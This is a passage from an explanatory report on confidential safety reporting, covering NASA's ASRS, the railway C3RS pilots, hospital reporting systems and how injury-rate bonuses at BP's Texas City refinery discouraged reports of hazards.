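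NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed in September 2025, puts the contract cost of processing ASRS reports at about $3 million a year, including $2.84 million for labour. NASA expected about 126,000 reports a year, which works out to roughly $24 each. ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, 131,224 in the twelve months to September 2024 (Koteskey and Hooey, 2024, *Part 135 and Business Operator Low Altitude Events*), and 11,992 in June 2026.

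NASA's briefing gives the analysts' combined experience, more than 600 years, but not their number. As a rough guess, the $2.84 million budget pays for about 20 people, assuming each costs the contractor $140,000 a year including overheads. Some 500 reports arrive every working day, or about 25 per person, and the staff also have to telephone reporters, code records and write alerts. This workload helps explain why most reports get only a quick reading. In the same month as the filing, NASA gave notice in *ASRS and Related Reporting Systems* (2025) that it meant to buy more report processing from Booz Allen Hamilton without inviting competing bids.

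Several rules protect the system's neutrality. NASA bars analysts, researchers and managers from holding continuing jobs with the FAA, airlines or similar organisations. It also pays the director's salary, which Connell, a former director, describes as a safeguard for independence. According to the FAA's circular, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA began running it. Pilots seem to believe this. When NASA asked for public comments on the system in 2025, it received 640, which it summarised as overwhelmingly supportive. Several pointed out that NASA has no power to punish anyone.

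Even so, the arrangement has weak points, and the most obvious is its funding. The FAA pays for a system that regularly exposes faults in the FAA's own charts, procedures and radio equipment, and it could cut that funding without breaking any promise to pilots. Ordinary budget cuts would do the same damage as a deliberate attempt to weaken the system.

Wiles reports in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that pilots worried about such cuts in 2025, although AOPA's airspace director said the association had been told that NASA's request for comments was a routine review.

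The waiver is also less secure than the ban on using reports. The ban is a regulation, which the FAA can change only through a formal process. The waiver is in an advisory circular, which by its own terms does not have the force of law. The FAA narrowed the waiver once, in 1979, and could do so again by issuing a new circular.

The rule against outside jobs applies to individuals and does not mention the contractor's other clients. A contractor that wanted work from the FAA might prefer not to annoy it. There is no evidence that this incentive has affected any report, but outsiders would find it hard to detect such an effect because they never see the reports that analysts decide not to process.

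The biggest change since 1976 is how reports reach NASA. NASA expected 126,000 reports a year: 107,100 forwarded by airlines from their own reporting programmes, 18,660 submitted through its website and 240 sent on paper. About 85 percent of reports would therefore go to an employer first. NASA argues in its filing that people report because they can go directly to NASA instead of to an employer or a regulator, but by its own figures only about 15 percent of reports arrive that way. NASA's neutrality matters most to people such as the Monterey pilot, who have no employer to report to.

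### Alerts, bulletins and studies

NASA's fastest response to a report is to send an alert to whoever could fix the problem. It issues Alert Bulletins for urgent hazards and For Your Information notices for lesser ones, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly telephone conference. In June 2026 it sent 35 alerts, about one for every 340 reports it received that month. Airports are the most common subject of the alerts.

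One alert began when a pilot noticed a patch of concrete beside runway 25L at Los Angeles International Airport. It looked like a taxiway but led nowhere, so a crew leaving the runway in poor visibility could have turned onto it. NASA sent the airport a notice in January 2023. The airport replied that the concrete was part of a road tunnel and could not be removed, and that its markings, green paint with a yellow "X", met the standards. But it agreed that the markings might be hard to see in bad weather, and promised to repaint the "X", enlarge it and move it closer to the runway.

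Hooey gives examples of problems that were fully fixed or turned out to be larger than one report suggested. Pilots complained that the lights set into a runway were so bright that they spoiled their night vision just before touchdown. The airport tried several settings, asked pilots which they preferred, and made a dimmer setting the default. In another case, a pilot reported that the wings of an aircraft retrofitted with winglets had oscillated in light turbulence. The FAA searched for similar events, found about 40, and began a formal review of what to do about them.

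These are NASA's chosen successes. Connell's figures for all 2,100 alerts from 2007 to 2016 are less impressive. NASA received 887 responses, which break down as follows:

| Response | Share of the 887 |
|---|---|
| Took action because of the alert | 21% |
| Started action because of the alert but had not finished | 12% |
| Had already started before the alert came | 15% |
| Disputed the facts | 21% |
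| Found too little information to act on | 13% |
| Agreed with the facts but saw no problem | 7% |
| Other | 11% |

NASA sent 2,100 alerts, and about 186 responses therefore reported that an alert had led to a completed action. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying. But NASA can't require a reply, and the reply rate seems to have fallen since the system's first three months, when most bulletins received one.

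Two of the rows show drawbacks of confidentiality. NASA does not check whether a report is true before sending an alert, so some recipients will reasonably dispute the facts. De-identification may also leave an engineer with too little information to find the fault.

Sometimes the recipients have long known about a problem. In the same issue of CALLBACK as the Monterey report, NASA published a controller's account of a jet approaching Teterboro, New Jersey, on a collision course with a small aircraft that was not in radio contact with anyone. The controller begs somebody to review the approach, which only the FAA can redesign, and adds, "Controllers have been screaming about this for years."

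NASA has published the newsletter CALLBACK every month since 1979. It is meant for people who might make the same mistakes as the reporters, rather than for those who could remove the hazards. Each issue consists mostly of reporters' own accounts, grouped around a theme such as icing or time pressure, with short introductions. The newsletter gets more than 1.5 million reads a year.

Researchers and airlines can search the database themselves, and have done so more than 420,000 times since it went online in 2006. When a government body such as the FAA or Congress needs an answer quickly, NASA's staff can analyse the reports on a subject within two to ten working days. They also carry out longer studies, including one that has run since 2007 on aircraft caught in the turbulent air behind other aircraft.

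Koteskey and Hooey's study of business and private aircraft that flew dangerously low illustrates what the narratives add. They found 732 records from January 2021 to July 2024. In one, the crew of a corporate jet prepared carefully to leave Van Nuys, an airport they seldom used, and checked that the flight computer matched the chart. After takeoff, the autopilot should have turned to a heading of 110 degrees, but it kept turning to about 090. While the pilots rechecked the chart to see which heading was right, a controller warned them that they were too low and told them to turn back and climb. The pilots concluded that they should have asked the controller at once, and that the second pilot should have put off a checklist and watched the flight path. Other crews can use this advice regardless of how often such events happen.

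NASA says ASRS also contributed to larger changes, including training crews to question each other and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. Reports were probably one influence among several, and NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Why the counts are not rates

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976, but the FAA advises against using them to identify trends or compare how common different problems are. The reports do not represent all incidents, because some people have never heard of ASRS, some groups have more reason to report than others, and people are more likely to report events that seem serious. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also warns that the agency does not verify reports. By comparing pilots' estimates with flight recorder data, the FAA has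 found that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

The database adds another filter, because analysts choose what goes into it:

records in the database = events × share reported × share selected

Suppose that pilots have 1,000 close encounters with drones in a year and report 10 percent of them, and that analysts add 20 percent of those reports to the database. The database gains 20 records. If the FAA then asks analysts to include every drone report, the next 1,000 encounters produce 100 records. A researcher counting records would see drone encounters rise fivefold, even though the actual number had not changed.

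Reporting rates are also hard to compare across occupations. In the year to September 2024, flight attendants filed 15.7 percent of reports and maintenance workers 3.3 percent. Whether mechanics are especially reluctant to report depends on who counts as a mechanic. Connell gives figures from 2011 and 2012 for both certificate holders and people working in the job. Flight attendants report nearly nine times as often as mechanics per certificate holder, but about twice as often per working person. Both ratios are approximate because the headcounts are more than ten years older than the reports, and they don't show whether cabins are more dangerous than hangars.

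NASA doesn't always follow its own advice. In 2023 it called the growing number of reports a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. It compared that year with 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet and reports had fallen from 107,879 to 65,656. Much of the increase must have come from people flying again, and the 2023 total was still slightly below 2019's. Crews may well have become more candid, but we can't tell from these numbers.

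The immunity also skews which events get reported. Pilots often file to get the waiver, as AOPA points out in its legal advice to members. They have the strongest reason to file after breaking a rule in a way the FAA could detect, such as flying at the wrong altitude or entering airspace without permission. A pilot who flies while exhausted but breaks no rule gains nothing from the waiver, so ASRS probably receives reports of a larger share of airspace violations than of flights by tired pilots.

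The FAA also cautions that people who have broken a rule may write their reports to look less at fault, though it believes this is becoming less common. They have little reason to do so, because a pilot needs only the strip to claim the waiver and the FAA cannot use the pilot's account as evidence. The Monterey pilot blamed the silent radio, but also admitted losing track of the airspace and choosing a poor route.

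Immunity isn't the only reason people file reports. Ground staff filed 6.3 percent of reports in the year to September 2024, and many of these workers, such as baggage handlers, have no FAA certificate to lose. The pilot who reported the misleading concrete at Los Angeles was describing a hazard, not confessing to a violation. The waiver probably brings in many reports that NASA would otherwise never see, but some people will report a hazard simply because they want it fixed.

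## Railways and hospitals copy the aviation model, 2000 to today

ASRS adopted a neutral recipient, confidentiality and a waiver of penalties at almost the same time, so no one can tell from its history which of them it needs. Railways and hospitals copied some parts of the model, changed others and left some out, so their results provide a rough test of which parts are necessary.

In 2000, Barach and Small looked for lessons that hospitals could take from reporting systems in other fields. They searched publications from 1966 to 1999, compared 12 systems outside medicine and interviewed directors of reporting systems. The systems all concentrated on near misses, gave people a reason to report voluntarily, protected reporters' names, and looked for causes in equipment and procedures as well as in the person who made the mistake. But the comparison doesn't show which of these shared features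 made the systems succeed, since a failed system might have had the same ones.

### How the railway system works

*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) traces the railway version to 2002. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railways as the FAA regulates flying, had noticed that accidents caused by human factors had hardly declined in a decade. Its database recorded what had gone wrong but not why, and railway workers had good reasons not to explain. Managers disciplined people who broke safety rules. Under a 1908 federal law, injured workers could win compensation only by showing that the railroad had been negligent. The amount depended on how the blame was divided, so each side had a financial reason to accuse the other.

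In 2003 the FRA brought railroads and unions together at a workshop. They liked the idea of a reporting system but needed two years to agree on the terms. The resulting Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) began at its first site in 2007.

Suppose a crew moving freight cars at night runs through a switch, the movable track that determines which way a train goes. The switch was set for the other track, so the wheels force it over and damage it, and the next train may derail there. The engineer sends a report to NASA, which handles it much as it would a pilot's and then passes the de-identified account to a peer review team at the engineer's own railroad.

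The team consists of union representatives, managers and an FRA inspector. They keep asking why the event happened until they reach a cause that can be fixed, such as a switch whose position is hard to see in the dark. They might then propose reflective markers. If the team can't make the change itself, senior managers decide whether to pay for it.

This last stage is the main difference from ASRS. NASA cannot make the recipient of an ASRS alert act on it, whereas C3RS gives the report to people inside the company who have already agreed to work on it.

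The promise to people who report also had to change. The FAA can waive the penalties a pilot fears after breaking a rule, but an engineer fears discipline from the railroad, so the railroad has to promise not to discipline people who report. The FRA also had to exempt participating railroads from its rules requiring them to revoke an engineer's certificate for certain violations. The FRA, the railroad and usually the unions sign a separate agreement for each site.

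A damaged switch is dangerous until somebody repairs it, so the crew must also tell a manager promptly. The manager then knows who did it, and only the promise of no discipline protects the crew. However, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026) notes that every current agreement excludes events that a manager or inspector saw happen. The review team can also reject a report that NASA has accepted, though the FRA calls this unusual. The FAA's waiver for pilots is simpler, since it applies even when the agency has its own proof of the violation.

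At first, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics received the reports from three of the four pilot sites, and NASA received none. The bureau collected them under a 2002 law that protects information collected by federal statistical agencies. The law let it keep the original reports and leave some locations in the versions it sent to the review teams. The bureau and each team exchanged data once a month by mailing a secure laptop back and forth.

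NASA, which later took over all the sites, destroys the originals instead. It doubted that voluntary reports counted as statistics, and it thought the law would make it harder to share safety information widely. NASA's method made it easier to warn other railroads, but it left the people at a single railroad with less detail than the bureau's method did.

### What happened at the four pilot sites

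The pilots ran on parts of two freight railroads, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, and two passenger railroads, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. The pilots covered about 6,000 workers in total, and each lasted five years. Ranney and colleagues worked mainly for the Volpe Center, a research centre of the Department of Transportation. Volpe also helped run the pilots, though through a separate team. The railroads asked for confidentiality, so the evaluation identifies each site only by number.

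| Site | Derailments counted | Before C3RS, or when little used | With C3RS | Change | Change in comparison area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human factors, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9%, not statistically significant |
| 2 | Caused by run-through switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | No comparison area |
| 3 | All causes, in yards, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20%, not statistically significant | No comparison area |
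| 4 | Human factors, per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | −41%, not statistically significant | −39% |

Site 1 provides the best evidence that the system prevented accidents. Its derailments fell by 41 percent, while derailments at a similar site on the same railroad did not change significantly. Site 1 had received many reports about derailments and had acted on them, for instance by adding a camera and making switches easier to see. However, it started with more than twice the derailment rate of the comparison site, so it had more room to improve and might have improved without the reporting system.

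Site 4's derailments also fell by 41 percent, but they fell almost as much in parts of the railroad without C3RS, so the evaluators concluded that the programme had made no difference at the site. Site 3's smaller fall is hard to interpret because the site had no comparison area and another safety programme was running at the same time.

Interviews at Site 2 suggested how reporting might have prevented derailments. Crews who damaged a switch used to try to fix it themselves to avoid discipline. They weren't trained to do it, and sometimes the next train derailed. Once C3RS protected them, they called a supervisor, who had the switch repaired properly. The promise of protection produced this benefit whether or not anyone analysed a report.

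The figures for Site 2 compare months in which someone reported a run-through switch with months in which nobody did. Most of the months without reports came before the programme started, so this is largely a before-and-after comparison. Snow can cause derailments, and the programme years were unusually snowy. The evaluators estimated that derailments would have fallen by close to 50 percent in ordinary weather.

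Injuries at Site 2 followed a similar pattern. They were 18 percent lower while the review team was making changes to prevent them. Then many of the team's members left at once, the work stalled for over a year, and injuries returned to about their old level. A general improvement in railway safety would not explain that reversal. However, the evaluators chose the periods with help from the site's own team, whose hopes for a good result may have influenced the choice.

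Some apparent successes are weak evidence of improved safety. Site 3 held 39 percent fewer disciplinary hearings, which saved it an estimated $890,000, but a promise not to discipline people will reduce hearings even if nobody works more safely. For the same reason, the evaluators refused to judge the programme's effect on speeding by counting engineers who lost their certificates. Speeding was the most common subject of reports, but the evaluators found no reliable way to measure whether it had declined.

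### The site with the most reports

Site 4 received more than three times as many reports per worker as any other site, but it was the only site where C3RS had no measurable effect on accidents. Many of its reports had too little detail to show what caused the event. Some workers apparently treated C3RS as a "get out of jail free" card, filing just enough to claim protection.

They had reason to be wary, because managers had introduced a harsher disciplinary system at the same time and one reporter lost six months' work over an offense related to his report. The unions left the fixes to management. At the other three sites, union members helped carry out changes, for instance by training their colleagues, and managers settled disputes about discipline in ways that kept people reporting.

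Ranney and colleagues conclude that detailed reports matter more than numerous ones, and that the programme worked at sites that ran it well. The second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because they judged how well a site ran the programme partly by whether people there thought it was valuable. A site with fewer derailments would naturally score better on that. Four sites are also too few to tell which of Site 4's problems caused its poor results.

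Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) later studied many more railroads in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*. They found that C3RS members had lower accident rates than other railroads in some cases, but not consistently over time. The comparison could not separate the effect of C3RS from the effects of everything else that members did differently. Only one of the railroads studied formally tracked whether its fixes had worked.

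The fixes were often modest. Of the 232 that Multer and colleagues classified, 43.5 percent were administrative, such as notices and changes of procedure, and 27.2 percent were signs and other symbols. Only 15.5 percent were engineering changes, which tend to be stronger because they don't rely on people remembering something.

Protecting reporters' identities also delayed the reports. NASA took 30 to 90 days to pass a report to the review team, partly because it held every report for at least 30 days so that managers could not easily connect it with a recent event. For urgent hazards, NASA introduced a separate warning that reaches the railroad within about five days. When analysts called reporters for more detail, only 50 to 60 percent responded. Some may not have trusted the process, and others probably didn't answer calls from unknown numbers.

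### The large freight railroads hold back

Both freight railroads left C3RS, including the one with the best results. Site 1 didn't trust that its identity would stay hidden in NASA's national database. Site 4 wanted to protect crew members only if the whole crew reported, in order to get fuller accounts. The local unions agreed but the national unions did not, and the site withdrew.

Cassity (2026) gives a different explanation in *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*. He writes that the two railroads left because they could no longer discipline workers for the most common events. Cassity is the safety and legislative director of SMART-TD, one of the main railway unions, and writes as an advocate. He also says the railroads left shortly after joining, although both completed the five-year pilot. Still, the two explanations overlap, because the dispute at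 Site 4 was about who should escape discipline.

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Residents had to evacuate, and the cleanup cost more than $1 billion. Six months earlier, only 23 of nearly 800 American railroads belonged to C3RS, the federal close call reporting system, according to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022). Within weeks of the derailment, all seven Class I railroads, the largest freight carriers, promised to join, according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*.

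Fortune (2024) reported that Norfolk Southern signed up in January 2024, but only for a one-year trial with members of two unions at three locations. The transportation secretary urged the other railroads to "back up their talk with action" in a U.S. Department of Transportation statement. That April, BNSF, another Class I railroad, reached an agreement covering its train dispatchers. Their union called the agreement a "pivotal moment" in a Business Wire release.

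The pledge has produced little since. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* listed 21 members on August 24, 2026, about as many as before the derailment. Norfolk Southern's trial was the only entry from a Class I freight railroad, and BNSF was not listed. Cassity says the railroads went back on their promise and demanded the freedom to keep disciplining people. The FRA set up a working group to negotiate common terms but disbanded it in March 2025 after deciding that more meetings were unlikely to achieve much.

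In April 2026 the FRA wrote the exemptions from its certification rules into permanent regulations, so railroads no longer have to apply for them. Joining remains voluntary. The need to apply was probably not what kept the large railroads out, since the FRA had never refused an application. Unions objected that the new rules let a railroad join without a union's signature, which they thought would make workers less willing to report. The FRA replied that requiring a signature would shut out workers who have no union.

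A trial at one unnamed Class I railroad ran into difficulties that might have been expected from the earlier pilots. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026), many workers doubted that the promises of confidentiality and protection would be kept. The railroad had dropped other safety schemes after a year, and this one was also due to last 12 months, although the railroad later extended it to about 18. Organisers introduced it over two days by talking to crews between jobs, so anyone off work missed the explanation.

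Each of the three terminals had its own review team. The teams knew their yards well enough to find causes even when reports lacked detail, but they rarely shared what they learned. One team found that some terminology was out of date and corrected it locally. When the researchers asked, its members agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but they had not proposed changing the wording there. TWA's pilots had lacked United's warning in 1974 because it stayed inside one airline, but this lesson did not even reach the same railroad's other terminals.

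### NASA's system for veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, copied ASRS more closely. Nextgov's *How will the Patient Safety Reporting System work?* (2000) describes a plan for NASA to handle hospital reports much as it handled pilots' reports, but with analysts who had medical expertise. The system opened to VA hospitals nationwide in 2002.

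But VA staff could already report to their own hospitals. *Confidential Reporting Systems*, from the VA's National Center for Patient Safety and archived in 2009, presents NASA's system as an additional channel. The centre says it gave near misses the same scrutiny as events that harmed patients. A nurse who nearly connected a tube to the wrong port could therefore tell people who knew the ward and were able to examine and change the equipment. Writing to NASA offered more privacy, but a de-identified report in a national database was less likely to get that equipment replaced.

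As Nextgov described it, the VA plan offered confidentiality but not the waiver of penalties that many pilots report to ASRS to get. The outside channel was therefore most useful to people who distrusted their own hospital.

The VA has since invested in internal reporting. The Defense Health Agency's *Joint Patient Safety Reporting* (2023) describes a single system that combines safety data from VA and military hospitals, whose own medical teams document errors and near misses. NASA's *Patient Safety Reporting System* still advertises the agency's version as available to private and federal medical facilities, but the NASA contact page lists requests for the reporting form as "currently under revision". NASA seems to be looking for partners rather than running a medical equivalent of ASRS.

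### Millions of hospital reports in England

By around 2015, the National Reporting and Learning System in England and Wales was receiving about 1.5 million reports a year, more than ten times as many as ASRS gets now. Most described routine events, and few came from doctors. Researchers had little evidence that reporting on this scale made patients safer.

In *The problem with incident reporting* (2015), Carl Macrae, a psychologist then at Oxford, argues that hospitals copied aviation's practice of collecting reports but neglected the more important work of investigating them. On this view, a report is only a prompt for somebody to find out what happened and change something. If a hospital has 200 reports of late medication and nobody with the time to visit a ward and ask why, another report adds very little.

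Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens replied in the same journal, in *Opportunities for incident reporting*. Their group had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from family doctors and other primary care services, and had developed a method for learning from them. They agreed with Macrae that hospitals shouldn't pursue more reports for their own sake, but thought organisers could fill known gaps by asking particular professions for reports on particular subjects. A large collection can also reveal problems that no single hospital would notice, such as a rare fault that each hospital sees once in five years.

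The two sides disagree more about whether hospitals have the capacity to analyse reports and act on the results than about whether analysis can work. The national system received 50,000 reports, a large number to analyse, roughly every 12 days. Critics of mass reporting argue that handling so much data distracts hospitals from the slower work of bringing staff together to investigate and fix problems. Neither argument rules out a national database, but Macrae's suggests that a hospital with money for one more post should hire an investigator before it pays for a better reporting form.

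Collecting reports is expensive. A doctor writing for the Society of Hospital Medicine estimated that one American hospital spent $1.6 million a year on staff time for writing, reading and acting on them. If the country's hospitals produced 30 million reports a year, they would cost $2.4 billion, or $80 each. The doctor thought that most of this work yielded no useful insight. NASA spends less than a third as much to process an ASRS report, although its figure excludes the pilot's time and the cost of any repairs.

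### Why some copies changed practice

Site 4 had an outside recipient and a promise of confidentiality but achieved nothing measurable, so those two features are not enough to make a copy of the aviation model succeed. Collecting more reports was not enough either, at Site 4 or in the English system. The better railway sites differed in how they followed up reports. People who knew the yard looked for a cause, and union members and managers worked together on the fix. At Site 2 the gains disappeared when that work stopped.

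Confidentiality still matters. Workers in the recent Class I trial doubted the promises made to them, and their review teams often received reports with too little detail to analyse easily. Protection seems to affect what people are willing to write, but the people who receive the reports determine whether they lead to any action.

Aviation also had an advantage that the others could not copy. The FAA controls the fines and suspensions that pilots fear, so one agency could promise protection to every pilot in the country. A train conductor mainly fears punishment by the employer, and the FRA can't promise protection on a railroad's behalf. It has to persuade each railroad to give up some of its power to punish, and a railroad that changes its mind can leave.

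## Performance indicators that encourage or suppress reports, 2005 to today

A company can promise not to discipline people who report and still discourage them by paying bonuses for low numbers of reported incidents. Such numbers are key performance indicators (KPIs), which a company uses to judge its own or its staff's performance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes the best-known example of a misleading safety indicator, at BP's Texas City refinery.

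On the morning of March 23, 2005, operators restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid in without letting any out. By early afternoon the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed about 8 feet. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack and caught fire, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured 180.

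Six days earlier, the head of the refinery had told his supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". BP's managers judged safety mainly by the recordable injury rate, which American companies calculate like this:

recordable injury rate = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a site with 2,000 employees and 20 injuries has a rate of 1. The rate includes a broken wrist but leaves out deaths and gas leaks that hurt nobody.

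In 2003 and 2004 this rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme. It accounted for 10 percent of the bonus, while cost control accounted for 50 percent. BP raised the site's bonuses despite three deaths there in 2004.

Meanwhile, the refinery was getting worse at process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. Leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, while the share of agreed process-safety fixes that the refinery completed fell from 95 to 79 percent. The manager in charge of process safety said this share had been falling since 2003, when BP removed it from the bonus formula. The refinery's repeated reorganisations could also have slowed the work.

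Many warnings went unreported. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the level gauge's range. The refinery's computers recorded this, but the operators didn't report it and the managers didn't look at the records. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 stated that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences".

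The bonus may not explain much of this silence, since only a tenth of the bonus depended on safety and workers also feared blame. The injury rate more clearly affected senior managers. BP executives had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence".

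### Do bonuses for low injury rates suppress reports?

Texas City is one refinery, and its bonus scheme was only one of its problems. GAO, which audits government programmes for the US Congress, studied such schemes more widely in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). It distinguished rate-based schemes, which reward workers for low injury rates, from behaviour-based schemes. According to Business Insurance's *Rate based safety programs may discourage reporting* (2012), behaviour-based schemes reward workers for reporting near misses or suggesting improvements. According to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012), GAO estimated from a 2010 survey that 22 percent of American manufacturers had rate-based schemes and 14 percent had behaviour-based ones. Only 25 percent had any scheme, so some must have had both.

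There is little evidence that rate-based schemes suppress reports. GAO found six studies of incentive schemes, only two of which looked at effects on reporting, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA needs to improve incentive program policies, GAO says*. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) reports that GAO interviewed 50 experts, some of whom thought rate-based schemes may discourage reports. GAO's warning therefore rests largely on expert opinion. GAO also acknowledged that a rate-based bonus may do no harm at a company with a good safety culture, according to Safety News Alert's *More OSHA guidance needed on safety incentives*.

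*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with a group bonus that could discourage people from reporting accidents. Gregersen, the researcher, gave each group of company drivers a fund of 200 Swedish kronor per vehicle, so a group with 30 cars started the year with 6,000. Each accident a driver caused cost the group 100 or 200 kronor, depending on its severity. At the end of the year, the group spent what was left on a party or a trip.

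Drivers in these groups put pressure on each other, which could make a driver more careful or less honest. Accidents are hard to hide because somebody has to repair the car, but a driver who brakes a metre short of a cyclist has no damage to repair. If the scheme had also charged for near misses, reporting this one would have cost the driver's colleagues money, and nobody would have known about it otherwise.

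### Two sites with 100 near misses each

Suppose two sites each have 100 near misses in a year. Staff report 80 of them at Site A and 20 at Site B. The company gives each site a bonus of $10,000 minus $100 for every report. Site A gets $2,000 and Site B gets $8,000, although the two are equally dangerous and Site B's managers know much less about its dangers. The quickest way for Site A's manager to catch up is to discourage reports.

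Suppose the company notices this and instead requires at least 100 reports a year from each site. Site B now needs 80 more, and the easiest ones to write are about loose mats and spilled coffee. Both sites meet the quota, but analysts have to read 80 trivial reports from Site B to find the 20 that matter.

A high count can also come from observations of the wrong things. In 2004, staff at Texas City filed 48,000 safety observations, about 130 a day, under a programme in which people watched each other work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the programme did not usually cover process safety.

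An aligned KPI improves when people report and fix problems, but not when they hide them. The number of reports fails this test whether the company rewards high or low numbers. The indicators in this table are better aligned, but people can still cheat on each of them to some extent.

| Indicator | How to cheat | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first response | Send automatic replies | Count only replies from someone who has read the report and can say what will happen next |
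| Share of fixes verified | Choose easy fixes, or tick the box without checking | Have an outsider inspect a random sample some months later |
| Repeat events | Stop reporting repeats | Look for repeats in machine records too |
| Share of machine-detected events that staff also reported | Report only what the machines record | Vary which machine records the company checks |

Even with these safeguards, the first three indicators can make a site that hides events look better than it is. Site B has a quarter as many reports as Site A, so it can answer them and fix the problems sooner, and fewer of its repeat events will be discovered. The best check is the share of machine-detected events that staff also reported, because it measures candour directly.

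Suppose that sensors at each site record 30 of the 100 near misses. Staff at Site A report 24 of those 30, or 80 percent, and staff at Site B report 6, or 20 percent. The company can then estimate how many near misses really happened:

estimated near misses = reports received ÷ share of machine-detected events that staff reported

This gives 100 near misses for Site A (80 ÷ 0.8) and 100 for Site B (20 ÷ 0.2). The company now knows that the sites are equally dangerous and that most of Site B's near misses go unreported. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way.

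The estimate is accurate only if staff are as likely to report events the sensors miss as events the sensors record. If Site B's staff learn what the sensors record, they might report only those 30 events. The share would then be 100 percent, and the estimate would be 30 and would omit the other 70 near misses.

The Texas City refinery already had the data for this indicator. Its computers had recorded the high liquid levels in the tower, but operators had not reported any of them.

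### Do hospitals with more reports have safer care?

Officials are tempted to compare reporting rates where machines record few near misses, as in most hospitals. Regulators in England have used incident reports to assess how safe hospitals are, according to *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015). But a hospital's reporting rate depends on what kind of hospital it is, as well as on how dangerous it is and how openly its staff report.

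A survey of Japanese hospitals, *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting*, shows how much the kind of hospital matters. The researchers contacted 3,215 hospitals, and 603 replied.

| Kind of hospital | Reports per bed per year | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Acute care | 4.36 | 2.92 |
| 200 beds or more | 4.40 | 3.61 |
| With a critical care centre | 4.86 | 3.91 |

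Acute hospitals treat sicker patients and carry out more procedures, so more can go wrong in them. They may also have more staff whose job is to encourage reporting. A regulator who ranked hospitals by reports per bed would partly be ranking them by how ill their patients were. Reporting rates also varied widely among hospitals of the same kind. For acute hospitals, the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical hospital is from the average) was 3.42, not much less than the average itself. The hospitals that replied may also have been unusually interested in safety.

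Comparing a hospital with similar ones, or with its own past, removes some of these differences. It still can't separate danger from candour.

### Aligning workers, managers, companies and regulators

At Texas City, people at every level had a reason to prefer low accident numbers. Workers' bonuses depended partly on the injury rate. Managers' performance contracts counted deaths, injuries, lost days and vehicle accidents, but included nothing about process safety. Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion found that managers paid closer attention to personal injuries because these counted for or against them while they were in the job; a neglected pipe might not fail until somebody else was in charge.

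BP's senior executives got an even more favorable account. A report to the chief executive on the refining business in 2004 described "real advancements" in safety and left out that year's three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversees workplace safety in the United States, also focused on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. According to GAO, it chose those sites using injury records that employers kept themselves. A refinery with a low recorded rate could therefore receive both a bonus and fewer inspections. CBS News reported that OSHA had carried out only one process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

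Changing the rewards at one level is not enough. Suppose a company pays workers $20 for each near miss they report, but cuts their supervisor's bonus each time. The supervisor can easily make reporting unpleasant enough that $20 isn't worth it. The company could reward the supervisor for reports too, but it may still want fewer of them if the regulator inspects the sites that report most.

The levels will agree only if each one gains from finding and fixing problems. Workers need a quick reply to their reports and a repair they can see. Managers need credit for verified fixes, including those that will show results only after they have moved on. Executives need to read about the worst near misses individually, because averages hide them. The regulator should treat unusually few reports from a site as a reason to visit.

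One OSHA programme exempts employers with exemplary safety management from routine inspections, but bars them from running bonus schemes based on injury rates. In 2012, GAO found that the guidance for OSHA's other cooperative programmes did not mention such schemes.

### Weighting near misses by severity

Even when people report honestly, counting events gives a loose handrail the same weight as a near meltdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power plants, avoids this by estimating how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. A review group recommended this kind of analysis in 1978. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged a reactor core (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024).

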